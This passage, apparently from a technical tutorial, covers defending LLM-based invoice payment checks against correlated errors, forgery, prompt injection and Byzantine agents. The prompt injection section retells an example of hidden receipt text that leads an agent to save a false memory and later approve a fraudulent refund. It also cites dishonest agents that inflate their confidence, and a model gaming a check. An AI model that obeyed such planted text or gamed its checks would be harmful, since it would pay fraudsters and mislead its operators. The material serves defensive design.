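As the company adds models, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving $s$. The standard model of dependent errors has no shared component like $s$, so its predicted all-wrong rate keeps falling towards zero. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the gap precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

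How often all the models were wrong together depended heavily on the question format. Chen found no multiple-choice graduate science question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same kind of question, all of them were wrong on 10 out of 79. With multiple-choice questions, some model in a large set will often guess correctly. Reading an amount from an invoice is closer to the free-answer format, since the model has no short list to choose from.

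If the alarm is based on disagreement, the company also needs to know whether the wrong answers match, since different wrong values still stop the payment. It should therefore record how often all its models are wrong and how often the same wrong value gets enough votes to pass.

Choosing the right model for each question is also hard. On an easier set of questions, Chen tried four programs that used the question's text to choose among 15 models. None reliably beat the best single model, even though perfect choices would have added 4.4 percentage points.

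### Two checkers and one false claim

Often one model checks another, and the company acts if both accept. For this case there is an exact formula. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between these errors. As Gorbett and colleagues show, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

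With error rates of 10% and 5%, this gives:

| Correlation | Both accept a false claim | Share of the first model's errors that the second misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% |

A correlation of 0.3 between the two models' errors makes undetected errors five times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At the maximum correlation, the first model also makes every error the second makes.

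Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual advice to take the second model from a different family, using classifiers that judge claims from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the false agreement rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

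Part of the reason was that two of the five families had only one model each, and these models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the second type of classifier had the same false agreement rate of 8.4% within and across families. Even then, the benefit is small because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest comes from the two error rates. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces false agreement from 2.5% to 1.8%, while halving the second model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.3 reduces it to 1.7%.

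False agreement rates varied far more between individual pairs than between the averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29% depending on the models and the dataset. Knowing which companies made two models therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well one will check the other. These results come from internal classifiers and true-or-false claims, so the exact figures may not apply to models that read amounts.

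### What makes errors less dependent

The most direct remedy is to give the second source different information. More models could not have answered the Colombian question, because none of them had seen the resolution it was about. Three models reading the same smudged scan are all missing the same digits. The purchase order helps because it doesn't come from that scan, and the measurement files helped in Wu and colleagues' vibration tests for the same reason. A link to the company's order database is therefore a better investment than a fourth model.

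*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to models that write and check software. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw also tends to treat that flaw as normal, so it is likely to miss it when checking. Different methods, such as fixed rules and mathematical proofs, don't share this tendency for the kinds of errors they cover. Ghanem argues this from theory and has not measured it, but the invoice example makes it plausible, because adding net and tax doesn't depend on how easy the page is to read.

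Small variations on one method do much less to reduce shared errors. Kohli found that the number of effective votes stayed roughly the same across three versions of the prompt, two temperature settings and step-by-step reasoning. In Nogueira and colleagues' programs, changing the language or prompt also mattered less than changing the model.

If the company wants several models, it should choose them by measuring how accurate each one is and how often they are wrong together. The models should be similarly accurate, because weak models can outvote a strong one. Across all groups of three from Chen's 15 models, the majority vote on difficult questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When Chen used six models of similar accuracy, votes among different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes among repeated answers from the best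 model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers. On the mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was only 2 points and could have been due to chance.

A company without labelled examples can still get some idea of which models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file compressor to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. To remove the effects of length and of common characters, Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with each text's bytes in random order.

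Pairs with less in common by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks Tieman and Markou tried, though the average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Adding similarity in meaning did not improve the prediction. They then chose groups of five models that differed most by this measure. With a majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy. That is a useful gain for a calculation that takes little compute, but most of the shared errors remain.

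The company can use labelled invoices to compare how often a checker misses the first model's errors with how often it misses errors from another source, as Ghanem proposes. Suppose a second model misses 10% of the wrong totals that a clerk inserted but 30% of those that the first model produced. The ratio is 3, so a test with only inserted errors would understate the second model's miss rate on the first model's errors by a factor of three.

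The best checker by this test may not be the most accurate model. Suppose one candidate is wrong on 5% of all invoices and repeats 30% of the first model's errors, while another is wrong on 8% but repeats only 10%. The second candidate lets through a third as many of the first model's errors. It also disagrees with correct readings more often, so the clerks get more false alarms.

The company should not show the first model's answer to whichever checker it chooses. Ghanem notes that this applies to human checkers too, because a clerk who sees the model's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. Even checkers that work separately read the same page, so anything a fraudster has written on it could mislead all of them.

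## What an attacker can do that a random fault cannot

Miss rates and beta factors describe accidental faults. Suppose a check catches 99.9% of the wrong totals that a model produces by mistake. That rate is almost useless for predicting how well the check will stop a fraudster, who can work out which kinds of false invoice it misses and send only those.

An attacker can also introduce several errors that are consistent with each other. Separate instruments hardly ever fail together in a way that preserves the relations between their readings, but a forger can double the amount of an invoice and keep it consistent by doubling just three numbers.

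Engineers who design for attacks therefore assume that the attacker knows the relations and can write any value into the sensors he controls. They ask how many sensors he would need to control, rather than how likely an error is.

### The security index

Chong and Kuijper (2016), in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, answer this question with a number called the security index, a term they took from work on power networks. It is the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must corrupt to remain undetectable. For readings $y = Hx$, it is

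$$\delta = \min_{x \ne 0} \; (\text{number of non-zero entries in } Hx).$$

The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where the "minimum distance" is the smallest number of symbols in which two valid messages can differ. If a transmission error changes fewer symbols than that, the result isn't a valid message, so the receiver detects the error.

An attack on the sensors adds some vector $a$ to the readings, so the residuals become $Va$. These are all zero only if $a$ has the form $Hc$, and no consistency relation can reveal an error of that form. By the definition of $\delta$, any such $a$ changes at least $\delta$ readings, so an attack that changes fewer than $\delta$ readings always leaves a non-zero residual.

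Correction is harder. Suppose the same readings have two explanations, $Hx + a$ and $Hx' + a'$, and each attack changes fewer than $\delta/2$ readings. Then $H(x - x') = a' - a$ has fewer than $\delta$ non-zero entries, which is possible only if $x = x'$, so the two explanations are the same. The program can therefore recover the true values if the number of corrupted readings is less than half the index.

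On the invoice, $H$ is $(1, 0.2, 1.2, 1)$ for the net amount, tax, total and purchase order. None of these entries is zero, so the index is 4. The program can detect any three corrupted readings and correct any one. The index depends on the relations as well as on the number of readings:

| Readings | Index | Always detectable | Always correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net, tax, total and order, with a reliable 20% rate | 4 | 3 | 1 |
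| The same four, with an unknown tax rate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Account number, on the invoice only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Account number, on the invoice and on file | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the tax rate is unknown, a forger only has to raise the tax and the total by the same amount to avoid detection. We can also count the changes needed to forge the account number, even though it isn't a quantity. It is the weakest field because, without a second copy to compare it with, the forger only has to change that one number.

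Tang, Kuijper and colleagues (2018), in *Linear system security*, turn the correction limit into a procedure. Where every sensor is enough to determine the unknown by itself, the program converts each reading into an estimate of the same quantity and takes a majority vote. For the invoice, it divides the tax by 0.2 and the total by 1.2, which gives four estimates of the net amount:

| Corrupted readings | Net | Tax ÷ 0.2 | Total ÷ 1.2 | Order | Majority |
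|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (1,260) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 1,000, correct |
| Tax and total (400 and 2,400) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Net, tax and total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000, wrong |
| All four | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000, wrong, with no alarm |

If an attacker corrupts three readings, the disagreement is still visible, but the vote gives the forged amount. Both papers leave out measurement noise, which is reasonable for printed figures.

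### Counting sources instead of readings

The index of 4 is misleading because a forger who can change one figure on the invoice can change all three with no extra effort. The engineer should therefore count everything that one attacker can change together as a single sensor, as with the three figures that a model takes from a wrong page. The invoice is then one sensor and the purchase order another, so the index is 2, which allows detection but not correction.

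Adding more models doesn't change this. If five models read the invoice, the program has 15 readings from the document and one from the purchase order, which would now be outvoted 15 to one. The index is 16 if the program counts readings, but the forger still needs to alter only one page. The problem remains even if the models' errors are fully independent, because all five may read the false figures without error.

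The warehouse record is a useful third source if the forger can't write to it. It raises the index to 3, so the company can detect two false sources and correct one. The prices that turn the warehouse's quantities into an amount should come from a contract stored separately from the purchase order. Otherwise, someone who alters the prices in the order changes two sources at once. The warehouse also has to count the goods, because a clerk who copies quantities from the supplier's delivery note only repeats the supplier's claim.

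The account number needs the same scrutiny. If the company updates its supplier file whenever it gets a letter requesting a change, the account numbers in the file and on the invoice may both come from the fraudster. The number of independent sources should be counted by who can change each record, which the company has to work out from its own procedures.

### Staying below the threshold

An attacker can avoid setting off an alarm by keeping the residual below its threshold, even if the residual isn't zero. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes a stealthy attack that does this while the real system moves towards an unsafe state. It cites a case in which someone pumped water out of an irrigation system while false level readings hid the loss.

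Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker has to know and do:

| Attack | Knowledge of the system | Has to read its data | Has to alter or block its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Yes | No |
| Denial of service | None | No | Yes |
| Replay of old readings | None | Yes | Yes |
| Constant bias | Limited | No | Yes |
| Covert attack | Complete | Yes | Yes |

Replay is worrying because the attacker only needs to record readings from a normal day and play them back during the attack. Teixeira and colleagues include Stuxnet, malware that could record and manipulate data in an industrial control network, among attacks with these capabilities. They add that its developers evidently knew the target well. The equivalent for the company is a genuine invoice that arrives a second time. Every figure on it is right, so the program has to check whether the order is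 still open.

Some attacks are undetectable by any method. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, define a stealthy attack as one for which no detector does better than a random guess. They show that such attacks exist, and can do serious damage, when a machine is stable only because of its controller. Roughly, the attacker supplies the readings of an imaginary machine that started in a slightly different state. These readings obey the physical laws, but because the machine is unstable on its own, its real state drifts far from the imaginary one.

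The attacker needs to know a lot to stay hidden. In the main case, he knows the machine's equations, its current state and the controller's commands, and he can alter every sensor. If he knows the state only imperfectly, how well he can hide depends on how accurate his knowledge is. For linear systems, he needs to know only the two matrices that describe how the state changes and how the sensors measure it.

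An invoice is easier to attack than a machine. Arithmetic and tax rates are public, and a dishonest supplier knows what was ordered, so the only secret is how much deviation the company tolerates. Suppose the order is for 1,000 before tax and the company accepts net amounts up to 100 above that. An invoice with a net amount of 1,090, tax of 218 and a total of 1,308 is consistent and raises no alarm, but the company overpays by 108, or 21,600 over 200 such invoices.

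A threshold still limits the damage, because the attacker has to keep each overcharge within the tolerance. With this tolerance, a false invoice can cost the company at most 120 if the purchase order is genuine. The company should therefore choose the tolerance partly by how much it could afford to lose if a supplier overcharged by the full amount every time. It can also use CUSUM to add up the differences for each supplier, since honest discrepancies should sometimes be in the company's favour.

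The attacker need not be a person, because a model optimised against a check may learn to satisfy the check without becoming more accurate.

### Instructions hidden in the document

A false number on an invoice corrupts the readings of that number. A sentence on the invoice can also corrupt other readings, because a language model may treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a web page, file or tool instead of from the user. A thermometer has no equivalent weakness, because the heat it measures can't act as an instruction.

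*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, on Schneier on Security, argues that curing hallucination would not be enough, because a model can interpret a corrupt input accurately and still produce a corrupt output. The essay contrasts this with radar, where physics limits what an opponent can fake, and concludes that "semantic observations have no physics". That is true of a document by itself, but physics does limit what an attacker can fake about the goods in the warehouse, and a purchase order that the supplier can't edit constrains an invoice in much the same way. The comparison is a good argument for checking text against something other than text from the same sender.

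*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and attributes all the documented attacks through tools to software that puts a tool's output into the model's context without marking it as untrusted. Chu did all the classification alone, so it is less certain that every attack has this cause. The weakness itself is well documented, though. Benchmarks that Chu cites found attack success rates above 60% on leading models of the time, and a study of commercial coding agents found rates of 50% to 80%.

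Everything a model writes after reading an untrusted document should therefore be counted as the same source as that document. This includes the order number it looks up, its opinion on whether the account number matches and any note it saves for later. Chu gives an invented example of a saved note, in which a customer sends a customer service agent a receipt with tiny text telling it to remember that this customer's large refunds need no verification. The agent saves this as background information. Six weeks later it approves a false refund of $2,000, and neither conversation looks unusual in the logs.

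A second model can help a little, because an instruction written to mislead one model may not work on a model from another family, and their outputs would then differ. However, some such instructions work on several models, and a plain false figure works on all of them.

### Groups of agents with a dishonest member

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different components. In the classical theory, $N$ components that exchange messages can agree despite $B$ Byzantine ones if $N \ge 3B + 1$. With only three components, a working one that receives conflicting reports from the other two can't tell which of them is Byzantine.

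The payment program has an easier problem because it collects all the readings itself, so no source can send different readings to different parts of the system. For $n$ copies of one reading, the security index is $n$, and the program can correct the errors as long as fewer than half of the copies are false. The stricter limit applies when agents must agree among themselves with no trusted program to count the answers.

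In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) study groups of this kind. They divide Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the rules but give wrong answers, and adversarial ones, which may do anything. Other agents can't tell from a single wrong message which kind sent it. But a faulty agent may correct itself after seeing better answers, so Lee and colleagues treat it as only temporarily Byzantine.

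In Self-Anchored Consensus, every agent answers the question and sends its answer to its neighbours. Each agent then scores all the answers it has, including its own, from 0 to 1. It discards up to $F$ of its neighbours' lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and writes a new answer using the rest. This repeats for six rounds. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on each agent's self-reported confidence, which a dishonest agent can set to the maximum.

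The method also needs enough connections between agents. Lee and colleagues require that no agent has more than $F$ Byzantine neighbours, and that the network is "$(F+1)$-robust", meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside that group. Every agent then has at least one neighbour left after discarding $F$ of them, and the network doesn't split into isolated groups. These conditions guarantee that information can spread, but whether correct information passes the filter depends on how well the agents score answers.

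The experiments used seven agents. In all but one of the tests below, four were strong models, two were weaker and one was adversarial. In the last, on problems from the mathematics competition HMMT, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. The table gives the strong agents' accuracy before and after discussion when every agent could talk to every other:

| Questions | Strong model | Self-reported confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
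|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The results are strong evidence against trusting self-reported confidence, since a single dishonest agent ruined most of the groups. They are weaker evidence that the new method resists attack, because the adversaries repeated wrong answers from a weak model and claimed full confidence, which is an attack on the older method. None of them tried to write answers that the other agents would score highly, and Lee and colleagues list testing only one type of attack as a limitation.

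The HMMT result also shows that discussion can lower accuracy. All four honest agents were right on every problem at the start, so a program that counted the seven first answers would have scored 100%. Six rounds of discussion lowered that to 93% and took 91 model calls per question instead of seven. Discussion did improve the answers on MATH-500, where the weaker agents' accuracy also rose from 42% to 55%. But a company that has a trusted program to count votes should compare any discussion method with a simple vote first.

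Neither approach would protect the company from a forged invoice. Seven agents that read it correctly would all report the same false total, although none of them is Byzantine.

### Does the classical theory apply to language models?

Chu argues that the classical guarantees against Byzantine agents are "inapplicable" to networks of language models. Classical methods assume that agents are deterministic and verifiable, but language models give varying answers for reasons nobody can inspect. They also assume a fixed number of Byzantine agents, but a compromised agent can compromise others.

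The objection about determinism is the weaker one. Chu supports it by crediting Jo and Park with a proof that language model agents need verification methods that no classical protocol provides. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) contains no such proof. It describes a working system built from classical parts. Worker models answer a question, and evaluator models score each answer on five criteria. A classical broadcast protocol ensures that every evaluator receives the same scores, and the system combines them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors.

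In one test, Jo started with eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones, which gave full marks to a sabotaged answer and zero to all others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators. With seven, it chose the sabotaged answer, even though the honest evaluators still had a majority of eight to seven.

The likely reason is that the dishonest evaluators agreed exactly while the honest ones varied. Seven identical points can pull the geometric median close to them, even against eight scattered ones. An ordinary median of the total scores would have done better. With seven dishonest evaluators, it equals the lowest honest score for a good answer (66 for the chosen one) and the highest honest score for the sabotaged answer (39). Variation among honest models therefore reduces the safety margin, as Chu suspects, by an amount that depends on how the scores are combined.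 The sabotage was also easy to see, because Jo had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of four, eight or 16 Qwen3 agents could settle on a number when none of them had a stake in the choice. They often failed even when all the agents were honest, and larger groups did worse. Mentioning possible Byzantine agents in the prompt made agreement less likely, and the success rate collapsed when the group included even one actual Byzantine agent.

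*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found similar failures in groups that satisfied $N \ge 3B + 1$. Putting classical filters around the models restored agreement when every agent could talk to every other, and improved it in sparser networks that met the theory's conditions. In filters of this family, a program discards the most extreme values an agent receives before the agent uses the rest.

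The classical theory fails when the agents are prompted to carry out the protocol themselves. It works much better when ordinary software carries out the protocol and the models only supply the values. This fits the theory, which does not require a Byzantine component to be predictable.

Honest agents that keep changing their answers are a separate problem. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority for one answer can become a majority for another in the next round, so stopping at the first majority is unreliable. Its protocol, Aegean, commits to an answer only when enough agents support it and that support has held for several rounds. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the protocol is safe and eventually finishes even though the agents behave randomly.

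Chu's objection about the number of Byzantine agents is much stronger. If a protocol needs at least $3B + 1$ agents to tolerate $B$ Byzantine ones, a group of seven can tolerate two. But one document with hidden instructions may mislead all seven, and one misled agent may pass the instructions on to others. No protocol can solve this by counting agents. The company needs a reason to believe that an attacker can't reach most of the sources at once, and running several copies of a model on the same input doesn't provide one.

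### Sources that the attacker cannot reach

One defense is to authenticate sources. A digital signature on an invoice proves that it came from the supplier and that nobody changed it on the way, which stops an outsider from altering the account number. It does not stop the supplier from billing for too much. Chu similarly notes that signed messages between agents prevent impersonation, but a compromised agent can still sign its messages. To catch a dishonest supplier, the company needs a separate source, such as the warehouse count.

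A second defense is to limit what untrusted text can influence. According to Schneier on Security, this is probably impossible inside today's models, because they process instructions and data as one stream of text and have no way to mark some of it as less privileged. If that is right, the separation has to be outside the model. The company can read the invoice with a model call that has no tools or memory and can return only the net amount, tax, total and account number. Ordinary software then finds the order and compares the account number with the one on file.

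Hidden instructions can still make the model return any figures the attacker likes. But the attacker could already do that by printing false figures on the invoice, so the injection gains him almost nothing, and comparing the returned figures with the order catches both. The restriction works because an invoice needs only four short fields. An agent that has to read an email thread and decide what to do about it can't be restricted this tightly, so the company also has to limit its actions.

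### When most sources may be false

Voting and correction fail once half the sources are corrupt. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs a weaker assumption but gives a weaker result. The method keeps every value that a large enough group of sensors supports, rather than choosing between conflicting sensors, and guarantees that the true value is among those values.

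In their simplest example, three sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 4, each with an error of at most 0.1. An attacker shifts two of them by about −10. The method returns two intervals, from −6.12 to −5.90 and from 3.83 to 4.03. The true value is in one of them, but the engineer can't tell which from the readings. If the attacker shifts only one sensor and the engineer can rely on that limit, the method requires two sensors to agree and returns a single interval, from 3.88 to 4.03.

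This works with as few as one uncorrupted sensor, provided that the uncorrupted sensors are enough to determine the state. The engineer must also know limits on the noise, a range that contains the starting state, and the largest number of sensors that an attacker might control. Large false values usually contradict the machine's known behaviour and are discarded, so the attacker again has to keep the false values small to have any effect.

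The method can give an ambiguous answer and require a lot of computation. It may have to examine every group of sensors that the attacker might not have compromised, and in the worst case the number of candidate sets grows exponentially over time. Niazi and colleagues suggest merging overlapping sets, which limits their number but makes the answer less precise.

Methods that return a single value can also require a lot of computation. Sensor noise makes even uncorrupted readings differ, so a program can't just look for identical ones. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) run a Kalman filter for every group of sensors that could be uncorrupted and choose a group whose residuals have the expected size over a long period. With 15 sensors, up to seven of them corrupted, that takes 6,435 filters. Mishra and colleagues prove that the resulting accuracy is the best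 achievable, but their method needs more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls.

A company with two or three sources has no such computing problem. If the invoice shows a total of 2,400 and the purchase order implies 1,200, the set-based answer is that one of the two is the true total, as long as at least one source is honest. That is enough to decide how much cash to keep available, which requires only the larger figure, but the company has to find out which figure is right before it can decide how much to pay.

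## Deciding what happens after an alarm

When net + tax − total comes to −60, the payment program can hold the payment, correct the total, read the page again or call a clerk. Holding the payment usually does little harm, since a supplier can wait a day or two. Pausing may not be an option for a chemical reactor or a car in traffic, because doing nothing can also cause harm.

### Choosing a response

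| Response | On the invoice | Works when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Hold the payment | Waiting does little harm | Held payments pile up |
| Use a substitute value | Calculate the total from net and tax | The program knows which reading is wrong | It overwrites the right figure |
| Fall back | Pay only recurring bills with fixed amounts | A simpler method is good enough for now | Slower or poorer service |
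| Retry | Read the page again | The error varies between tries | A bad output passes in the end |
| Roll back | Return the agent to the step before it chose the page | The earlier state was sound | The agent repeats the fault |
| Ask a person | A clerk reads the total | The clerk has time and the right information | The clerk approves without looking |

The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action, how long the process can wait, and whether stopping is safe. The company can easily cancel a queued payment but may never recover a transfer to a fraudster, so its checks should run before the transfer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the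 rest to a person for approval. The company might forbid payments to accounts that aren't on file and allow small payments to long-standing suppliers when every residual is zero.

Stopping was unsafe for some driverless cars in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm remotely before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one day. Asking a person is reasonable for one car at one junction, but the power cut made many cars ask at once. This created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way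 to two fires.

After an alarm, a system can keep running by replacing the rejected output with an acceptable one. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, the safety filter can change a forbidden recommendation to the nearest permitted one. If the maximum green time is 45 seconds and 25 have passed, a recommended 30-second extension becomes 20 seconds. This works because a slightly shorter green light is nearly as good. It would make no sense for an account number, because the valid number closest to a wrong one probably belongs to someone else.

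### Propose, validate and fall back

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, combine several of these responses in one loop for process plants. Conventional controllers keep running the plant, and a language model only suggests how to change their settings or operating mode after a fault:

1. Monitoring software detects a fault and describes it, for example as deposits in a reactor's cooling jacket.
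2. A program looks up related facts about the plant, such as which valves serve the jacket and what their limits are, and adds them to the prompt.
3. The model proposes an action from a permitted set, in a fixed format.
4. A separate validator accepts or rejects the proposal before anything in the plant changes.
5. If the validator accepts, the controllers receive the new settings. If it rejects, the program adds the reason to the prompt and the model tries again.
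6. When the retry budget runs out, an engineered safety procedure takes over.

The validator calculates

$$z = V(x, \hat{a}, K, M)$$

where $x$ is the state of the plant, $\hat{a}$ the proposed action, $K$ the stored knowledge about the plant and $M$ a model of how the plant behaves. The language model's confidence does not enter into the decision.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) traces the practice of putting untrusted components behind trusted ones to the Simplex architecture of 1998, and tests a version of it with a small language model. The model had to work out from written requirements which sensor signal to use and with which sign. It produced finished plans for 21 of the 22 tasks that had no determinate answer, and an external gate rejected all 21. But when İşcan replaced the model with a blank placeholder, the gate released the same 83 plans as before, so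 the model had contributed nothing to the plans that passed.

### Symbolic and simulation-based validation

Vyas and colleagues compare two kinds of validator. A symbolic validator checks a proposed action against written rules and a description of the plant. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a simulation, applies the action and calculates what happens next.

| | Symbolic | Simulation-based |
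|---|---|---|
| Catches | Valves that don't exist, forbidden changes of mode, the wrong pump for a route | Targets the plant can't reach, recovery that takes too long |
| Misses | Problems that appear only as the plant responds | Faults or behaviour missing from the simulation |
| Cost per try | Almost nothing | Most of the time each try takes |
| Affordable retries | Many | Few |

Suppose the cooling jacket is fouled and its valve is already fully open. A proposal to lower the temperature target passes the symbolic check because the new target is within the permitted range, but the simulation shows that the temperature would keep rising. A proposal to reduce the inflow, so that the reaction produces less heat, could pass both checks. For a payment, a symbolic check tests whether the supplier is approved and the order is open. The closest thing to a simulation is entering the payment in a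 copy of the accounts, which might show that two unpaid invoices together exceed one order.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested the loop on simulated plants with two small, older OpenAI models. On the reactor, GPT-4.1 mini found an acceptable action in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o mini in 23. Each run allowed up to five retries, and runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures even if the plant kept operating. The models differed most when the cooling valve was stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all ten of these runs, typically after about two rejections, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in four, all on the first attempt. Feedback corrected occasional mistakes but didn't help when a model had misunderstood the fault.

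The runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the plant and the model. That is fast enough for slow processes but far too slow for a machine that must react in milliseconds. The simulation also covers only faults that someone has already modelled, so it can't show that a response to a new kind of fault is safe.

### Limiting the harm of any output

An engineer can also design the system so that no output can break the most important limit, whether or not a validator recognizes the output as bad. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, does this for a simulated transmitter that divides its power among eight channels. A conventional optimizer sets the power of each channel. Every few seconds, a language model reads the operator's instruction, such as "Prioritize channels 7 and 8", and may change only the channels' priority weights and the total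 power budget. Software then processes its reply:

- Negative weights become zero, and the software scales the rest so that they add up to 1. If all the weights are zero, it gives every channel the same weight.
- A power budget outside the permitted range moves to the nearest limit.
- The software averages the new settings with the old ones, which dampens sudden changes.
- If the reply is missing or unreadable, the last valid settings stay in force.

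Suppose the current budget is 40, the permitted maximum is 50 and the model outputs a new budget of 400. The software reduces the 400 to 50, then averages that with the current budget to get 45. The optimizer then scales down the channel powers if they add up to more than 45.

The power limit holds whatever the model writes, but a model that misunderstands the instruction can still favour the wrong channels and give poor service. For payments, the company can set a daily limit per supplier and pay only into accounts on file. If a payment exceeds the limit, the program should hold it instead of reducing it. With a limit of 5,000, for example, the reduced payment would be wrong whether the true total is 1,200 or 12,000.

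### The danger in retries

Each retry gives the validator another chance to accept something bad. Suppose the validator passes 10% of bad proposals and the model can't solve the case, so every proposal is bad. The probability that at least one of $n$ independent tries gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

This is 10% for one try, 27% for three, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

The risk is smaller when the model can sometimes solve the case. Let $s$ be the probability that the validator accepts a proposal on a given try, and let $b$ be the probability that a proposal is both bad and accepted. A program that retries until something passes then ends with a bad proposal with probability $b/s$, after $1/s$ tries on average. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive this law as part of a theory of what agents cost to run. If the validator accepts every good proposal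 and 10% of bad ones, the results are:

| Chance that one try is right | Bad proposal accepted, no limit | Bad proposal accepted, at most three tries | Passed to the fallback after three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% | 22% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 27% | 73% |

A limit of three tries makes almost no difference in easy cases but prevents many bad acceptances in hard ones. The right limit depends on how often the validator passes bad proposals. If it passes 10% of them, two tries at an unsolvable case carry a 19% risk of accepting one. If it passes 1%, the risk is just under 10% after ten tries.

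Vyas and colleagues recommend limiting retries by how often the same kind of failure recurs rather than by the total number of tries. This is sensible because a repeated failure suggests that the model can't solve the case. The total still needs a limit, since a model that fails differently each time may eventually make an error that the validator misses.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent. If the model repeats the same misreading, an exact check rejects it every time, and retrying wastes time. Feedback can increase the risk of accepting a wrong answer, because a model told that net + tax doesn't equal the total may change the tax until it does. The program should name the failed test and have the model read the page again, without asking it to edit its previous answer.

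Retries can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when retrying flagged answers is worthwhile. Let $N$ be the number of flagged answers and $\pi$ the share of them that are wrong. If a retry corrects a share $R$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $D$ of the right ones, the number of right answers changes by

$$N\left[\pi R - (1 - \pi)D\right]$$

In the earlier payment example, 90 of 288 daily alarms were true. If a second reading corrects 40% of the bad payments flagged and spoils 5% of the good ones flagged, the company gains 36 correct payments and loses about 10. If it corrects only 10% of the bad ones, the company gains 9 and still loses about 10. The paper's best policy raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. When the two readings of an invoice differ, it is safer for the program to keep both and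 call a clerk than to replace the first automatically.

If the validator accepts a bad output the first time, no retry happens. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), the available checks accepted some answers that later failed stricter tests. Acceptance ended the process, so these answers got neither a fresh attempt nor a repair.

### Rolling back and naming the failed check

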